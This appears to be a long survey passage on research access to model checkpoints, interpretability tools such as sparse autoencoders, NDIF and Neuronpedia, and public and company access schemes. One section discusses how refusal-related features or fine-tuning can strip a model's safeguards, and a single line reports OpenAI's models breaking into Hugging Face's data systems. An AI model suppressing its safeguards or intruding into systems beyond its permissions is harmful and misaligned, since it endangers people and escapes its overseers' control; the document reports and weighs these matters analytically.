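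*Learning to Read Out* (2026) shows that the choice of checkpoints can greatly change what a crosscoder finds. It trained one on checkpoints of Pythia 1B, and 24.1% of the features peaked early and then faded. This looked like a fact about how the model develops, especially because OLMo 2 7B had few such features. But when it trained another crosscoder on 32 checkpoints of Pythia 1B, starting at step 256, the share dropped to 0.02%. Removing the early steps from the first crosscoder's results left the share at 25.4%, so the fading features came from including nearly untrained checkpoints when fitting the crosscoder. Anyone reporting a pattern of this kind should try at least two selections of checkpoints.

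### What a series costs to store and run

At two bytes per parameter, one checkpoint of a 12-billion-parameter model takes 24 GB and a full series

154 × 24 GB ≈ 3.7 TB

The same series of checkpoints for a 70-billion-parameter model takes 21.6 TB. All 16 Pythia models together take about 15 TB. Restarting training also requires the optimiser state, which brings each checkpoint to about 12 bytes per parameter and the 12-billion-parameter series to 22 TB.

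A computing centre can afford disks of this capacity, but moving and loading the files is harder. The table gives the estimated time to run one batch of patching on each of 154 checkpoints, based on Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' timings and a download speed of 125 megabytes a second.

| | 12 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 3.7 TB | 21.6 TB |
| Downloading the series | 8 hours | 48 hours |
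| Loading each checkpoint once | 23 minutes | 1.9 hours |
| The patching itself | About 3 minutes | 6 minutes |

Co-tenancy, in which several researchers share one loaded copy of a model, keeps the cost of a shared service down but saves little here. Each checkpoint is a separate model, and the person who requests step 87,000 is probably the only one who wants it that month. As a result, the processors spend nearly all their time loading checkpoints while other users wait.

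Loading checkpoints on request makes such work possible, but its efficiency depends more on the order of the work. A researcher who runs ten experiments on the 70-billion series one at a time needs 1,540 loads, or about 19 hours of loading. Running all ten on each checkpoint before moving to the next cuts that to 1.9 hours, and a host could batch different users' requests in the same way. Caching a popular series on disks near the processors saves everyone after the first user the 48 hours of downloading.

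Many questions also don't need every checkpoint. If an ability appears once and stays, a researcher can test the middle checkpoint, discard the half without the change, and repeat. This finds the interval where the ability appeared after loading about eight checkpoints. The search would miss a temporary dip like the one in the name-copying study, so it makes sense to test a few evenly spaced checkpoints first.

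Stored activations help when several groups study the same text. One layer's output for 100,000 tokens takes about 1 GB per checkpoint in Pythia 12B, or 158 GB for all 154 checkpoints. Researchers could train probes on these files without loading the model. Saving all 36 layers for every checkpoint would take 5.7 TB, more than the weights themselves. Patching, steering and computing gradients still require running the model, so stored activations can replace model access for only some experiments.

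For now, the strain is smaller than these figures suggest. Most published checkpoint series are for models that a laboratory can run on one good processor, including Olmo 3 32B, whose weights take 64 GB. Apertus 70B is one of the few fully open models large enough to make a hosted service clearly worthwhile. The models researchers most need NDIF for, such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1, have no comparable public series.

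### Why developers keep checkpoints back

Developers rarely explain in public why they withhold checkpoints. Ai2 gave an unusually plain reason, a technical fault. Outsiders have to infer the other reasons from the downsides a release would have for the developer.

Maintaining published checkpoints is a burden even for a willing developer. In the Hugging Face discussion *Steps stage 1 incomplete weights?*, KnutJaegersberg reported that some checkpoints of OLMo 2 32B were missing files. A reply confirmed that two were incomplete and promised to upload them again. Somebody has to check hundreds of these copies, most of which few people will ever open. Even so, checking checkpoints costs far less than making them. Ettinger and colleagues put Olmo 3 32B at about $2.75 million of processor time, and an outsider who wants the missing checkpoints would have to spend much of that again. A developer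 short of staff could publish a few dozen well-chosen checkpoints.

Outsiders can sometimes recreate missing checkpoints cheaply if the training data and code are public. cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* reran the first 100 steps of Ai2's fine-tuning recipe and saved five checkpoints for a study of when models begin to remark that they are being tested.

Commercial companies probably withhold checkpoints mainly because of competition. A series of checkpoints reveals how a model improved and when the developer changed its training recipe, and a rival could continue training from one of them. Companies could avoid much of this risk by releasing the series a year or two late, when the recipe has lost most of its value. Openness can also help developers. In a conversation published by Interconnects, a newsletter by an Ai2 researcher, the OLMo team said they found the causes of a failed 70-billion-parameter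 run partly by comparing their set-up with that of Amber, a fully open model from another group. The help came mainly from Amber's data and settings, so the example supports openness in general more than releasing checkpoints.

Developers also have a safety reason to withhold early checkpoints, which refuse fewer harmful requests. Olmo 3's base model gave unsafe answers about ten times as often as the final Instruct model on SORRY-Bench. This argument is weak for open-weight models, because fine-tuning can remove the refusals anyway. It is stronger for closed models, whose developers would have to keep the files and offer access to the checkpoints through a controlled service.

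Researchers study the models whose checkpoints they can get. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning affects factual accuracy, used Olmo 3 to examine the later stages of training because Qwen 3's data mixture and its checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning were unavailable. Much of what the field knows about how language models develop during training therefore comes from Pythia and OLMo, and nobody outside the companies that make the most widely used models can check how far it applies to them.

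## Who can use interpretability tools for open-weight models

Tools narrow the choice of models to study, as checkpoints do. Researchers rarely build everything themselves. They use a code library to read and change activations, and often a trained artefact, such as a sparse autoencoder already fitted to the model. Both require programming skills and either a machine that can run the model or an account with a host such as NDIF. A hosted interface, a website that runs models for its visitors, requires only a browser but offers only the models and experiments that its owner has set up.

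### Code libraries

Developers give the parts of their models different names. A researcher reaches the layers of GPT-2 with `model.transformer.h` but those of Llama with `model.model.layers`, so code for one fails on the other. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) compares two ways of handling this. TransformerLens, a library from 2022, reimplements every model with a common structure. Experiments then look the same on all of them, but somebody has to write a new version of each architecture, and its numerical results can differ slightly from the original's. NNsight runs the original code from Hugging Face's `transformers` library, which avoids these numerical differences but keeps each developer's names.

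Dumas wrote nnterp as a thin layer on top of NNsight that gives model parts the same names across more than 50 model variants, so `model.layers_output[5]` is the output of the sixth layer in each of them. When nnterp loads a model, it also checks that activations have the expected shapes and that changing them changes the output. The output format of Qwen and Llama layers changed in version 4.54 of `transformers`, much as GPT-2's did between versions of NNsight. The `transformers` change caused unnoticed bugs in many experiments, but nnterp's checks caught it on the first day. Dumas describes them as sanity checks, not a guarantee of correctness.

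Libraries also take time to support new models. The architectures Dumas had tested by November 2025 included Qwen 3 and gpt-oss but none of DeepSeek's own. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) presents a newer library, interp-engine, which uses the same names for 34 points in a model across all architectures. It can run DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has about 280 billion parameters. Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's code on that model, but in the post's demonstration interp-engine finished about seven times faster. Both figures come from the library's developer. Lin's team also compared interp-engine's output with other libraries' output on more than 50 models and found errors in some of those libraries, which is a good reason to repeat a surprising result in a second library.

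### How a sparse autoencoder is made

To make a sparse autoencoder, a developer first runs the model on a large amount of text. For every token, the developer saves x, the list of activations at one place in one layer. An encoder then turns x into a much longer list of features, f, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from them. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write these two steps as

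f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here σ sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, and training adjusts the thresholds along with the weights W and b. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the layer's activations, and f gives the amount of each direction to add. Training reduces the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is λ times the number of nonzero features. Without the second term, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once, and f would be no easier to read than x.

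If the penalty λ is 0.001 per active feature, rebuilding an activation from 100 features with a squared error of 0.20 gives a loss of 0.30. Using 150 features might cut the error to 0.17, but the loss would rise to 0.32, so training favours using 100. McDougall and colleagues mostly used a variant of this penalty based on the distance from a target number of active features per token, such as 10 or 100.

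Training produces numbered features without labels. To label one, researchers usually collect the passages on which it is most active and have another language model describe what the passages share. These labels can be wrong, so a careful user checks how the original model's answers change when the feature is turned up or down. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* acknowledges that its autoencoders capture only a fraction of the model's computation, and that nobody yet knows whether this is a fundamental limit of the method.

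An autoencoder fits only the layer and model it was trained on. Its directions are lists of numbers, and the meaning of each position in a list is specific to that layer. Separately trained models use the positions differently, and if their activations have different numbers of entries, the autoencoder's matrices can't be applied. Within one model, later layers hold different information from earlier ones, and the typical size of activation values can vary by orders of magnitude between layers.

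An autoencoder trained on one model can partly carry over to a fine-tuned version of it, because the two models remain similar inside. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues started with the base models' autoencoders and continued training them on the chat models' own answers.

### What a full set costs

Gemma Scope 2 covers Google's Gemma 3 models in all five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The basic set has autoencoders at three places in every layer, each in two widths and at two levels of sparsity. For the largest model, which has 62 layers, that makes

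62 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 744

autoencoders, and the chat version doubles the number to 1,488. The release also includes transcoders, which learn to reproduce what an MLP computes and help researchers trace how features in one layer give rise to features in later ones. Some transcoders span all the layers at once. Their parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, and DeepMind trained them only for the two smallest models.

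Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters to make Gemma Scope 2. Storing that much data would cost $2.2 million a month at $20 per terabyte, a typical list price for cloud storage. For the original Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind (2024) saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, about a fifth as much, and used about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. Google trained that model on 8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, 15% is about 6.5 × 10²² operations, or about 45,000 hours on one Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its peak speed.

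Training a single autoencoder costs far less. *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* describes one with 16,384 features, trained on roughly 50 million tokens, that covers the MLP output of one layer. By a similar estimate, running the 9-billion-parameter model on that much text takes less than an hour on one H100. A student can afford that, and it may be enough for a question about one layer.

Storing activations becomes a problem again with the largest models. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* announced the first autoencoders for DeepSeek-R1, and the published files cover one layer. For a model as wide as R1, saving the activations for 500 million tokens of text would take 7.2 terabytes for one layer and 437 terabytes for all 61.

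Using a finished autoencoder is easier than making one, but it still requires running the model. Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b* lists a separate autoencoder with 81,920 features for each layer of that model. According to BestHub's *Alibaba's Qwen‑Scope*, the encoder and decoder each have 81,920 × 5,120 weights, so one layer's autoencoder takes 3.4 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. The model takes 54 gigabytes at half precision, so it fits on an 80-gigabyte processor along with one layer's autoencoder. The autoencoders for all 64 layers have about 54 billion parameters, twice as many as the model, and take 215 gigabytes.

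Methods that need less compute can give researchers a first look at models that nobody has covered this thoroughly. The Jacobian lens, from Anthropic's July 2026 paper on a global workspace, uses gradients averaged over a set of prompts to translate activations into words from the model's vocabulary. *jspace lenses*, a volunteer's collection, used 100 prompts for some Gemma 4 models, while *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* used only 25 for the much larger model of the same name. It is unclear whether 25 are enough, but someone could find out by fitting the lens again on other prompts and comparing the two. *ICA Lens* uses independent component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find directions in the activations without training a large autoencoder.

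### What a browser offers

Neuronpedia is the largest public collection of these artefacts that people can explore without writing code. Visitors can search more than 50 million features and other directions by description, enter a sentence to see which features become active, or steer a model and read its changed answers. According to Neuronpedia, programs can also access everything on the site. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) announced the release of the site's code and four terabytes of data, so another group could run a copy.

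Neuronpedia's free service suits small experiments better than large ones. One of its newer tools, the natural language autoencoder, uses one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Users can make 120 explanation requests an hour, each covering at most 16 tokens, unless they ask for more. At 1,920 tokens an hour, explaining a 100,000-token text would take about 52 hours. Some collections are only for browsing. In *Qwen Scope*, for example, visitors can see stored examples for Alibaba's autoencoders but can't run their own sentences through the model.

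NDIF's Workbench lets visitors use a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B. *NDIF*, a conference abstract by the project's team, describes Workbench as a platform for rapid exploration and teaching. Neuronpedia lists no autoencoders for the 405B model, so anyone who wants labelled features has to choose a smaller one. Either site is a good place for people from other fields, such as linguists or neuroscientists, to find out whether a question is worth pursuing. Once they need a control condition that the site doesn't offer, they have to write code or find a collaborator who can.

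### Which models have public tools

By October 2026, Neuronpedia listed 40 models. All have about 32 billion parameters or fewer except Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table also includes artefacts that suppliers have published elsewhere.

| Family | Public artefacts | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Autoencoders and transcoders for every layer, 270M to 27B | Google DeepMind |
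| Gemma 4 | Autoencoders and Jacobian lenses | Individual researchers |
| Qwen 3 and 3.5 | Autoencoders layer by layer for several models, including 27B and 30B; a lens for a 122B model | Alibaba, volunteers |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.3 | Autoencoders for 8B and 70B | Goodfire, Fudan University |
| Olmo 3 | Autoencoders for 7B and 32B | Individual researchers |
| gpt-oss | Autoencoders for 20B | An individual researcher |
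| DeepSeek | Autoencoders for one layer of R1 (671B); lenses for V4-Flash (about 280B) | Goodfire, volunteers |

Chinese models make up about a third of Neuronpedia's list, with twelve from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from DeepSeek. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the paper on Alibaba's own autoencoders, covers both ordinary models and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Many of the largest open-weight models use the mixture-of-experts design.

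Interpretability tools are harder to find for the leading Chinese models. Neuronpedia lists none for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which Fortune (2026) cites as an open model that rivals the leading American ones on benchmarks. Somebody may have published one elsewhere, as volunteers did for the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, but a researcher would probably have to make their own. Lin and Chanin asked readers of *Welcome to the J-Space* (July 2026) to contribute Jacobian lenses for larger models and other model families. Their largest lens at the time was for Llama 70B, so the later addition of DeepSeek-V4-Flash was a significant advance.

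Even for a small new model, the available tools may not suit a researcher's purpose. In September 2026 one user published sparse autoencoders for all 64 layers of Qwen3.8-27B. According to *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, the user trained them only on programming text, in order to select features for training a second model. Further training on code also made them worse at reconstructing the model's reasoning text. Someone studying deception or political bias in that model should test how well the autoencoders reconstruct ordinary conversation before trusting the features.

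### Who supplies the tools and how access can end

Interpretability tools best cover the model families whose developers built the tools themselves. For other families, coverage depends on which outside groups take an interest. Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its own models, but it has released natural language autoencoders for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, along with code for tracing circuits. Decode maintains Neuronpedia and SAELens, a library for training and loading autoencoders. It depends on donations, and its supporters include Anthropic and Open Philanthropy.

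Organizations that supply interpretability tools can change their priorities. Google DeepMind's team said in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had given fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The Gemma 4 autoencoders on Neuronpedia come from an individual researcher, David Chanin. Volunteers can keep a model family usable for interpretability research, but they are unlikely to store another 110 petabytes of data.

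Companies can also withdraw services. Goodfire once let outsiders steer Llama 3.3 70B through its own interface, but it had retired that interface by February 2026. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes the autoencoders the company had already published, which cover one layer of each model. By November 2025, Neuronpedia was running the 70B model with Goodfire's autoencoder, according to Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. Users still had to rewrite code written for Goodfire's interface, but nobody had to train a new autoencoder. For R1, Goodfire also published databases of the passages that activate each feature most, because most independent researchers would struggle to run the model, according to Goodfire's *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*.

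Licences restrict use in less visible ways. Google released Gemma Scope 2 under CC-BY-4.0, which lets anyone copy and adapt it with credit, but the Gemma models have separate terms that users must accept before downloading the weights. *jspace lenses* applies Google's terms to its Gemma lenses because it treats them as derived from those weights. Its code has a standard open-source licence.

Alibaba's conditions are stricter. Qwen allows people to use its autoencoders to interfere with a model's capabilities only for scientific research. It also bans several kinds of harmful content, automatically ends the permission of anyone who breaks the terms, and keeps the final say on what the terms mean. Yet *Qwen-Scope* recommends the same autoencoders for practical model development. The terms are unlikely to affect a university group measuring features, but a company that wants to steer a product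 built on Qwen would be wise to ask Alibaba first.

Governments could restrict access to open models more than any supplier could. Fortune reports fears that officials in Washington will restrict these models, partly because of the Chinese ones. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* reports Nvidia's warning that limits on open-source AI and on models from China could hurt its business. For example, a rule against running Chinese models at publicly funded American centres would take R1 away from NDIF's users and leave researchers at those centres without many of the models that have the best tools. Researchers in other countries could keep using the files they already have.

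### Dependence on Hugging Face

Researchers use Hugging Face at almost every stage of this work. It distributes the weights of most open models and nearly all the artefacts in the table, and its `transformers` library provides the model code that NNsight and nnterp run. NDIF also uses Hugging Face to check whether a user has permission to work with a model.

Nvidia, which makes most of the processors that AI developers use, announced on 3 September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, according to Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion* (2026). The Energy Mag expects the deal to close in the first half of 2027. Fortune reports that Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia a year before the announcement, reportedly because it did not want one dominant investor.

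According to Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would remain open to the whole AI industry, and an Nvidia vice-president told reporters that the company had an incentive to keep it neutral. Nvidia does have that incentive, because it sells processors that people can use to run the open models they download. It has less reason to keep the software working equally well on rival chips. SiliconANGLE suggests watching whether competing chips keep their place in the documentation and whether Hugging Face's team still sets policy for the site.

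Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told critics that anyone can copy its open-source code and start a rival version. SiliconANGLE considers that threat a stronger safeguard than any promise. It protects the `transformers` library, which others could maintain, but it protects the collection of models less well, because a rival would have to pay for the storage and persuade Meta, Google and others to set up their download conditions again. The purchase doesn't greatly change the risk from the US government, since Hugging Face was already an American company subject to the same laws.

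Researchers can reduce their dependence at little expense, whatever Nvidia does. The autoencoders for every layer of Qwen3.5-27B take up about as much space as one or two large computer games, and a university library could keep copies of such files where the licence allows it. Researchers can also record the exact revision of each file they used, as *jspace lenses* does, so that others can tell whether the file has changed. This check gained practical importance in July 2026, when, DW reports, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's data-processing systems.

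### Whether open tools help people remove safeguards

Someone who can find the activations behind a model's refusals can also try to suppress them. Labelled features make those activations easier to find, and steering takes less memory than fine-tuning all of a model's weights. Goodfire removed some features from its autoencoders before release because it was concerned about harmful uses. It removed about 3.5% of them for Llama 3.3 70B and 30% for Llama 3.1 8B, including features that never became active. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crime.

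The main reply is that people who hold a model's weights don't need interpretability tools to undo its safety training. Casper and colleagues noted that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples already does this. Some versions of fine-tuning need little more memory than running the model. Removing features from an autoencoder also leaves the model unchanged, so anyone with the weights can look for the missing direction by other means. The removal therefore mostly inconveniences researchers who study harmful behaviour. Goodfire seems to have recognised this, since it offered safety researchers the full versions on request.

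Defenders of open tools also say the tools can strengthen safeguards. Goodfire mentions better protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, and Neuronpedia hosts a tool for monitoring and stabilising a chatbot's character. These defences can help a company protect a model it runs for others, but they don't protect a copy on someone's own computer, because the owner can leave them out.

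Goodfire also argued in 2024 that publishing autoencoders added little risk of biological weapons or mass persuasion because the open models of the time were not capable enough. That argument is weaker now, since open-weight models have improved a great deal since Llama 3.3. But if a model would be dangerous without its safeguards, the most important decision is whether to publish its weights. Interpretability tools would become a larger concern if developers learned to make safety training resist fine-tuning but not changes to the model's activations. Hosted interfaces are easier to control because their owners can block particular features, limit requests and close accounts.

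## Who is eligible, and what happens after an award

At list prices, a month's storage of the data behind Google DeepMind's tools for Gemma 3 would cost about as much as NDIF's grant provides in a year. Governments and AI companies run schemes for researchers with far fewer resources than DeepMind, but these schemes differ in whom they admit and what they provide.

### How universities fell behind

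Academic laboratories produced about 65% of large AI models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024). The paper examined 650 notable models and counted a model as large if it was in the top quarter for computation among models of its time. In 2022, teams from industry alone produced about 81% of the large models. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, industry laboratories made 16 by themselves and universities made one.

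The same paper compares the hardware behind 2,333 papers at NeurIPS 2021, a major machine-learning conference. Teams with industry members reported hardware five times as powerful as that of other teams, and about 30% of industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics. The gap exists partly because of money, but also because large clusters need dedicated engineers, while doctoral students mostly work alone or in small teams.

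Many academics turned to models that companies had released. Google published BERT, an early language model, in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers on BERT and related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Interpretability research on Meta's Llama models follows the same pattern. These releases give academics good models to work on, but companies decide which models to release.

These counts end in 2022, and the newer evidence is indirect. The survey by NDIF's developers found that the models that interpretability researchers study fell further behind released models in size between 2019 and 2024. The processor time for Ai2's Olmo 3 32B cost more than NDIF's grant provides in an average year. The gap is evidently still wide, though neither comparison measures how much computing power universities have. NSF's support for Ai2 suggests that public funding can help pay for a strong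 open model.

More processors would close only part of the gap. The forum post *Model access for third parties* lists five reasons, in order of expected severity, why outsiders may have to work with worse models than a company's own staff. Companies may never release their best models, release them late, add safeguards that don't apply to insiders, charge too much or limit requests, or prevent outsiders from fine-tuning. The post gives no measurements, but its list is useful for checking what an access scheme can achieve. Free credits, for example, help only with the price.

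### Whether NDIF is open to everyone

NDIF offers its publicly funded computing to "educational and research users with a U.S. affiliation or collaborator", who create an account through CILogin, a service that lets people sign in with their university's credentials. Yet on its sign-up page, NDIF offers a free key, describes all the hosted models as open for public use and doesn't mention a U.S. requirement. NDIF (2025) also called two smaller DeepSeek models open to all researchers when it added them that February. Anyone in the world can run the NNsight software on their own hardware.

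The two statements probably concern different things. "Open for public use" seems to mean that researchers no longer have to apply for a particular model, as they did in the pilot for Llama 3.1 405B, while the other rule concerns who can use NDIF. Some outside evidence supports the stricter reading. lmprobe's *Remote Execution*, the documentation for a third-party tool for training probes, warns that NDIF "currently restricts access to US-based users". That page is undated, omits the option of a US collaborator, and covers a feature that lmprobe's developers had not fully tested. Still, it agrees with NDIF's own rule and with NSF's announced goal for the grant of giving US researchers access.

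The affiliation rule most likely holds, so a researcher abroad will probably need an American partner. It is less certain how strictly NDIF enforces the rule. NDIF writes that the computing "will be available" on these terms, which could describe a plan. A university login can confirm where a researcher works but not whether they have an American partner, so NDIF would have to check that by hand or take the researcher's word for it. "Collaborator" could also mean a co-author, a partner on a grant or someone willing to vouch for the applicant.

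### Public computing in the US and Germany

The pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to computing power, models and data from federal agencies and companies. According to NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, researchers can get open models and datasets through the pilot's website but have to apply for computing time and for interface access to certain models. Researchers who want to study a model's internals need the computing time, because the interfaces usually give only black-box access.

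NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the eligible US institutions: universities, nonprofits, government bodies at every level, federally funded research centres, and start-ups or small businesses with federal grants. Rules that NAIRR Pilot (2025) presented in September require every user, not just the project's leader, to work through an eligible organisation that is physically in the United States. Citizenship doesn't matter unless a particular resource has its own rule. An American at a university in Paris would need only a partner at a university in Ohio to use NDIF, but under NAIRR's rules only the partner could run the experiments.

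Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, a copy of the call that opened in May 2024, promises a decision by the end of the month on requests that arrive by the 15th. A request sent on 16 September would wait for the October review. Awards last 12 months. Besides ordinary research awards, the NAIRR Pilot offers smaller start-up projects, resources for teaching, and "deep partnerships" in which a company works closely with selected researchers.

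UIDP, an association of universities and companies, counted more than 340 awards and put NSF's investment at $30 million, with another $80 million a year in in-kind contributions from industry. The public scheme therefore relies heavily on private donors, some of which build AI models. *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* describes NSF's plan for an operations centre that would work with the pilot's contributors and prepare to take over running the pilot, so the rules may change.

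NHR@FAU's *Request LLM API key & documentation* describes an experimental service at a national computing centre in Erlangen, which mainly serves German universities. Users send prompts to models on the centre's own machines through an interface compatible with OpenAI's, so code written for OpenAI's models needs little change, but this type of interface doesn't return activations. The centre warns that demand sometimes overwhelms the service. Maintenance and technical problems also made it mostly unavailable from 31 August to about 8 September 2026.

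If the centre runs its models with vLLM, it could open their internals to selected users through NNsight's wrapper.

### What the companies offer

*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) lists six current programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic that give researchers credits, seats or both. Credits pay for requests that a researcher's program sends to a model, while a seat is a personal account on a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. Neither normally includes access to a model's activations, gradients or weights.

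| Scheme | Main condition | What it gives | Access to internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDIF | A US affiliation or collaborator | Experiments on hosted models | Yes, for open-weight models |
| NAIRR pilot | Work through an eligible US organisation | Computing time, data and some model interfaces | Yes, if the researcher loads an open-weight model |
| NHR@FAU | Mainly German universities | Requests to hosted models | No |
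| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Academic or nonprofit research | Credits | No |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Academic research | Seats | No |
| Anthropic's External Researcher Access and AI for Science programmes | Academic or nonprofit research | Credits | No |
| Claude Team Plan for Scientists | A verified scientific research group | Seats | No |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | An eligible life-science organisation | A mixture | No |

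Company programmes can be large. In August 2026 Anthropic announced 10,000 free or discounted seats, enough for 400 groups of 25. A chemist who wants help with the literature may find a seat more useful than anything NDIF offers. Credits also suit safety researchers who need many samples of a model's answers.

Company programmes can support researchers in several countries. Microsoft gives academics access to leading models, including groups in India, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and Britain. One of the Swiss group's papers is about controlling the output of black-box models without seeing their logits. That is a sensible way to work within the limits of such a grant, but it doesn't explain how the models work.

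### From award to use

Lavinda, a chemist, studied the period between winning access and being allowed to use it, which she calls the "authorization gap". A company may have opened an account for a research group before the group's university has decided whether the group can use it, or for what.

She began with 15 publicly documented routes to access, as they stood on 19 September 2026. To qualify, a route had to offer frontier models, model interfaces or computing suitable for AI; name academic or nonprofit researchers; publish its terms; and still be open or have a future round. Ten qualified: the six company programmes, NAIRR, and schemes at Stanford, the University of Toronto and a Connecticut consortium. She excluded general cloud credits from Google and Amazon because their pages didn't mention AI, and three other routes, including a British pilot at the Hartree Centre, because their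 deadlines had passed.

She then coded each programme's documents on ten points, with help from an AI model. She did this twice, with the answers from each pass unavailable during the other.

| Finding, out of ten programmes | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| States explicit conditions for eligibility | 9 | 9 |
| Accepts only certain types of institution | 5 | 5 |
| Doesn't state how long access lasts | 6 | 6 |
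| Reports no measure of use or results | 7 | 7 |
| Doesn't state who is responsible for use or added members | 5 | 7 |
| Shows no clear path from award to intended use | 8 | 9 |

Lavinda expected to find many hidden requirements that only an institution could meet. She found only three across all ten programmes and reports that her hypothesis failed. Applicants can usually tell whether they qualify, but they have more trouble finding out what happens next.

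The last row of the table combines confirmed, possible and unclear obstacles. The first pass found one confirmed, one possible and six unclear, while the second found none confirmed, five possible and four unclear. The only confirmed obstacle was in the Claude plan for scientists, the programme in Lavinda's own case study. The totals of 8 and 9 therefore reflect vague documents and can't show how many researchers get stuck.

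The two passes also often disagreed on that point. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching answers and pₑ the share expected by chance. The passes agreed on five programmes of ten, and chance alone would produce about 3.1 matches, which gives

κ = (0.50 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.28

The two model-assisted passes agreed perfectly (a value of 1) on what each programme gives, which institutions it admits and how long access lasts. Those results are therefore more reliable, though both passes could have made the same mistake.

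Lavinda's result also depends on which page she captured. She counts NAIRR among the six programmes with no stated duration, but the 2024 call that Argonne reproduced gave projects 12 months. The page in her sample omitted this, so her finding describes that page better than it describes the programme. Her count of programmes that measure use may be too high. She included one of the three, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, because of general figures on how scientists use ChatGPT rather than data on the programme's own recipients.

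### Eighteen days at one university

The second part of Lavinda's study follows one award at a US university that she doesn't name. She led the research group and administered its workspace, which had 25 seats. Under the provider's terms, she could add members of her laboratory once the company had verified her. Under the university's policy, however, staff were to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one, and the department would pass the request on for review.

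Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the workspace for scientific literature, public datasets and computational work. She excluded confidential and restricted data, and asked what approval she needed. The system created a ticket automatically. Eighteen days later, nobody had answered the question, asked for documents or named the person who would decide. She says the university still had not replied when she published the paper.

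Eighteen days is about 5% of a one-year award, and not especially long for a university to review a new supplier. The case would be more persuasive if it had lasted six months. Lavinda was also a participant with an interest in the outcome, and her screenshots don't show the date of her request. She acknowledges these limits and doesn't claim that the university refused or that anyone behaved improperly. One case can show that a researcher may follow a published policy and still not get a decision, but not how often that happens.

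Her suggested remedies take little effort. Programmes could report what share of awards lead to real use, how long recipients take to start, whether their institutions have approved the use, whether the work is still going after, say, 90 days, and who is responsible for added members. Universities could publish who decides, what evidence they need, which data they allow and how soon they expect to answer. The University of Maryland already documents several ways for its staff to get Claude, including ways it does not support centrally.

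NDIF's users could face the same problem, although NDIF was not in Lavinda's sample. A university that reviews free AI tools may also want to review NDIF, because it receives researchers' prompts and code. Patching experiments on sentences about the Louvre should be easy to approve. A linguist who wants to study how a model represents patients' medical notes would have a harder time getting approval, and might do better with a smaller model on the university's own machines.

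### Independent researchers, small colleges and people abroad

Independent researchers have the fewest routes to public computing. NAIRR doesn't accept applicants without an eligible organisation, and a one-person company needs a federal grant. NDIF might accept an independent researcher who has a US collaborator, but an American who works alone would have to ask what counts as an affiliation. Credits may be easier to get, since half of the programmes in Lavinda's study have no strict rule about the type of institution. With no IT department to wait for, an independent researcher could start the day the credits arrive, but they would bear sole responsibility and have only black-box access. For work on internals, they can run a small open-weight model at home or use Neuronpedia's free tools.

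Small colleges are formally eligible for almost everything. NAIRR's start-up projects are meant for people without the resources to prepare a larger request. On its page about the pilot, Microsoft encourages proposals from rural areas, minority-serving institutions and states in EPSCoR, a federal programme for places that receive little research funding. But encouraging proposals does not reserve capacity for them, and a college with a small IT staff may struggle to review the services that come with an award. Colleges could share that work. If a consortium such as the one in Connecticut reviewed each service once and published its reasoning, every member could start from the same documents.

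Outside the United States, access depends a lot on whom a researcher knows. Someone with a former supervisor in Boston may get onto NDIF in a day, while an equally good researcher with no American contacts must first find a partner, who then has some power over the project and perhaps a claim to authorship. Neither can use NAIRR without moving to a US organisation. They can still apply to companies, use a national service where one exists or download a model, but none of these will help much with studying the internals of a 405-billion-parameter model if their university can't run it.

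### The case for national limits

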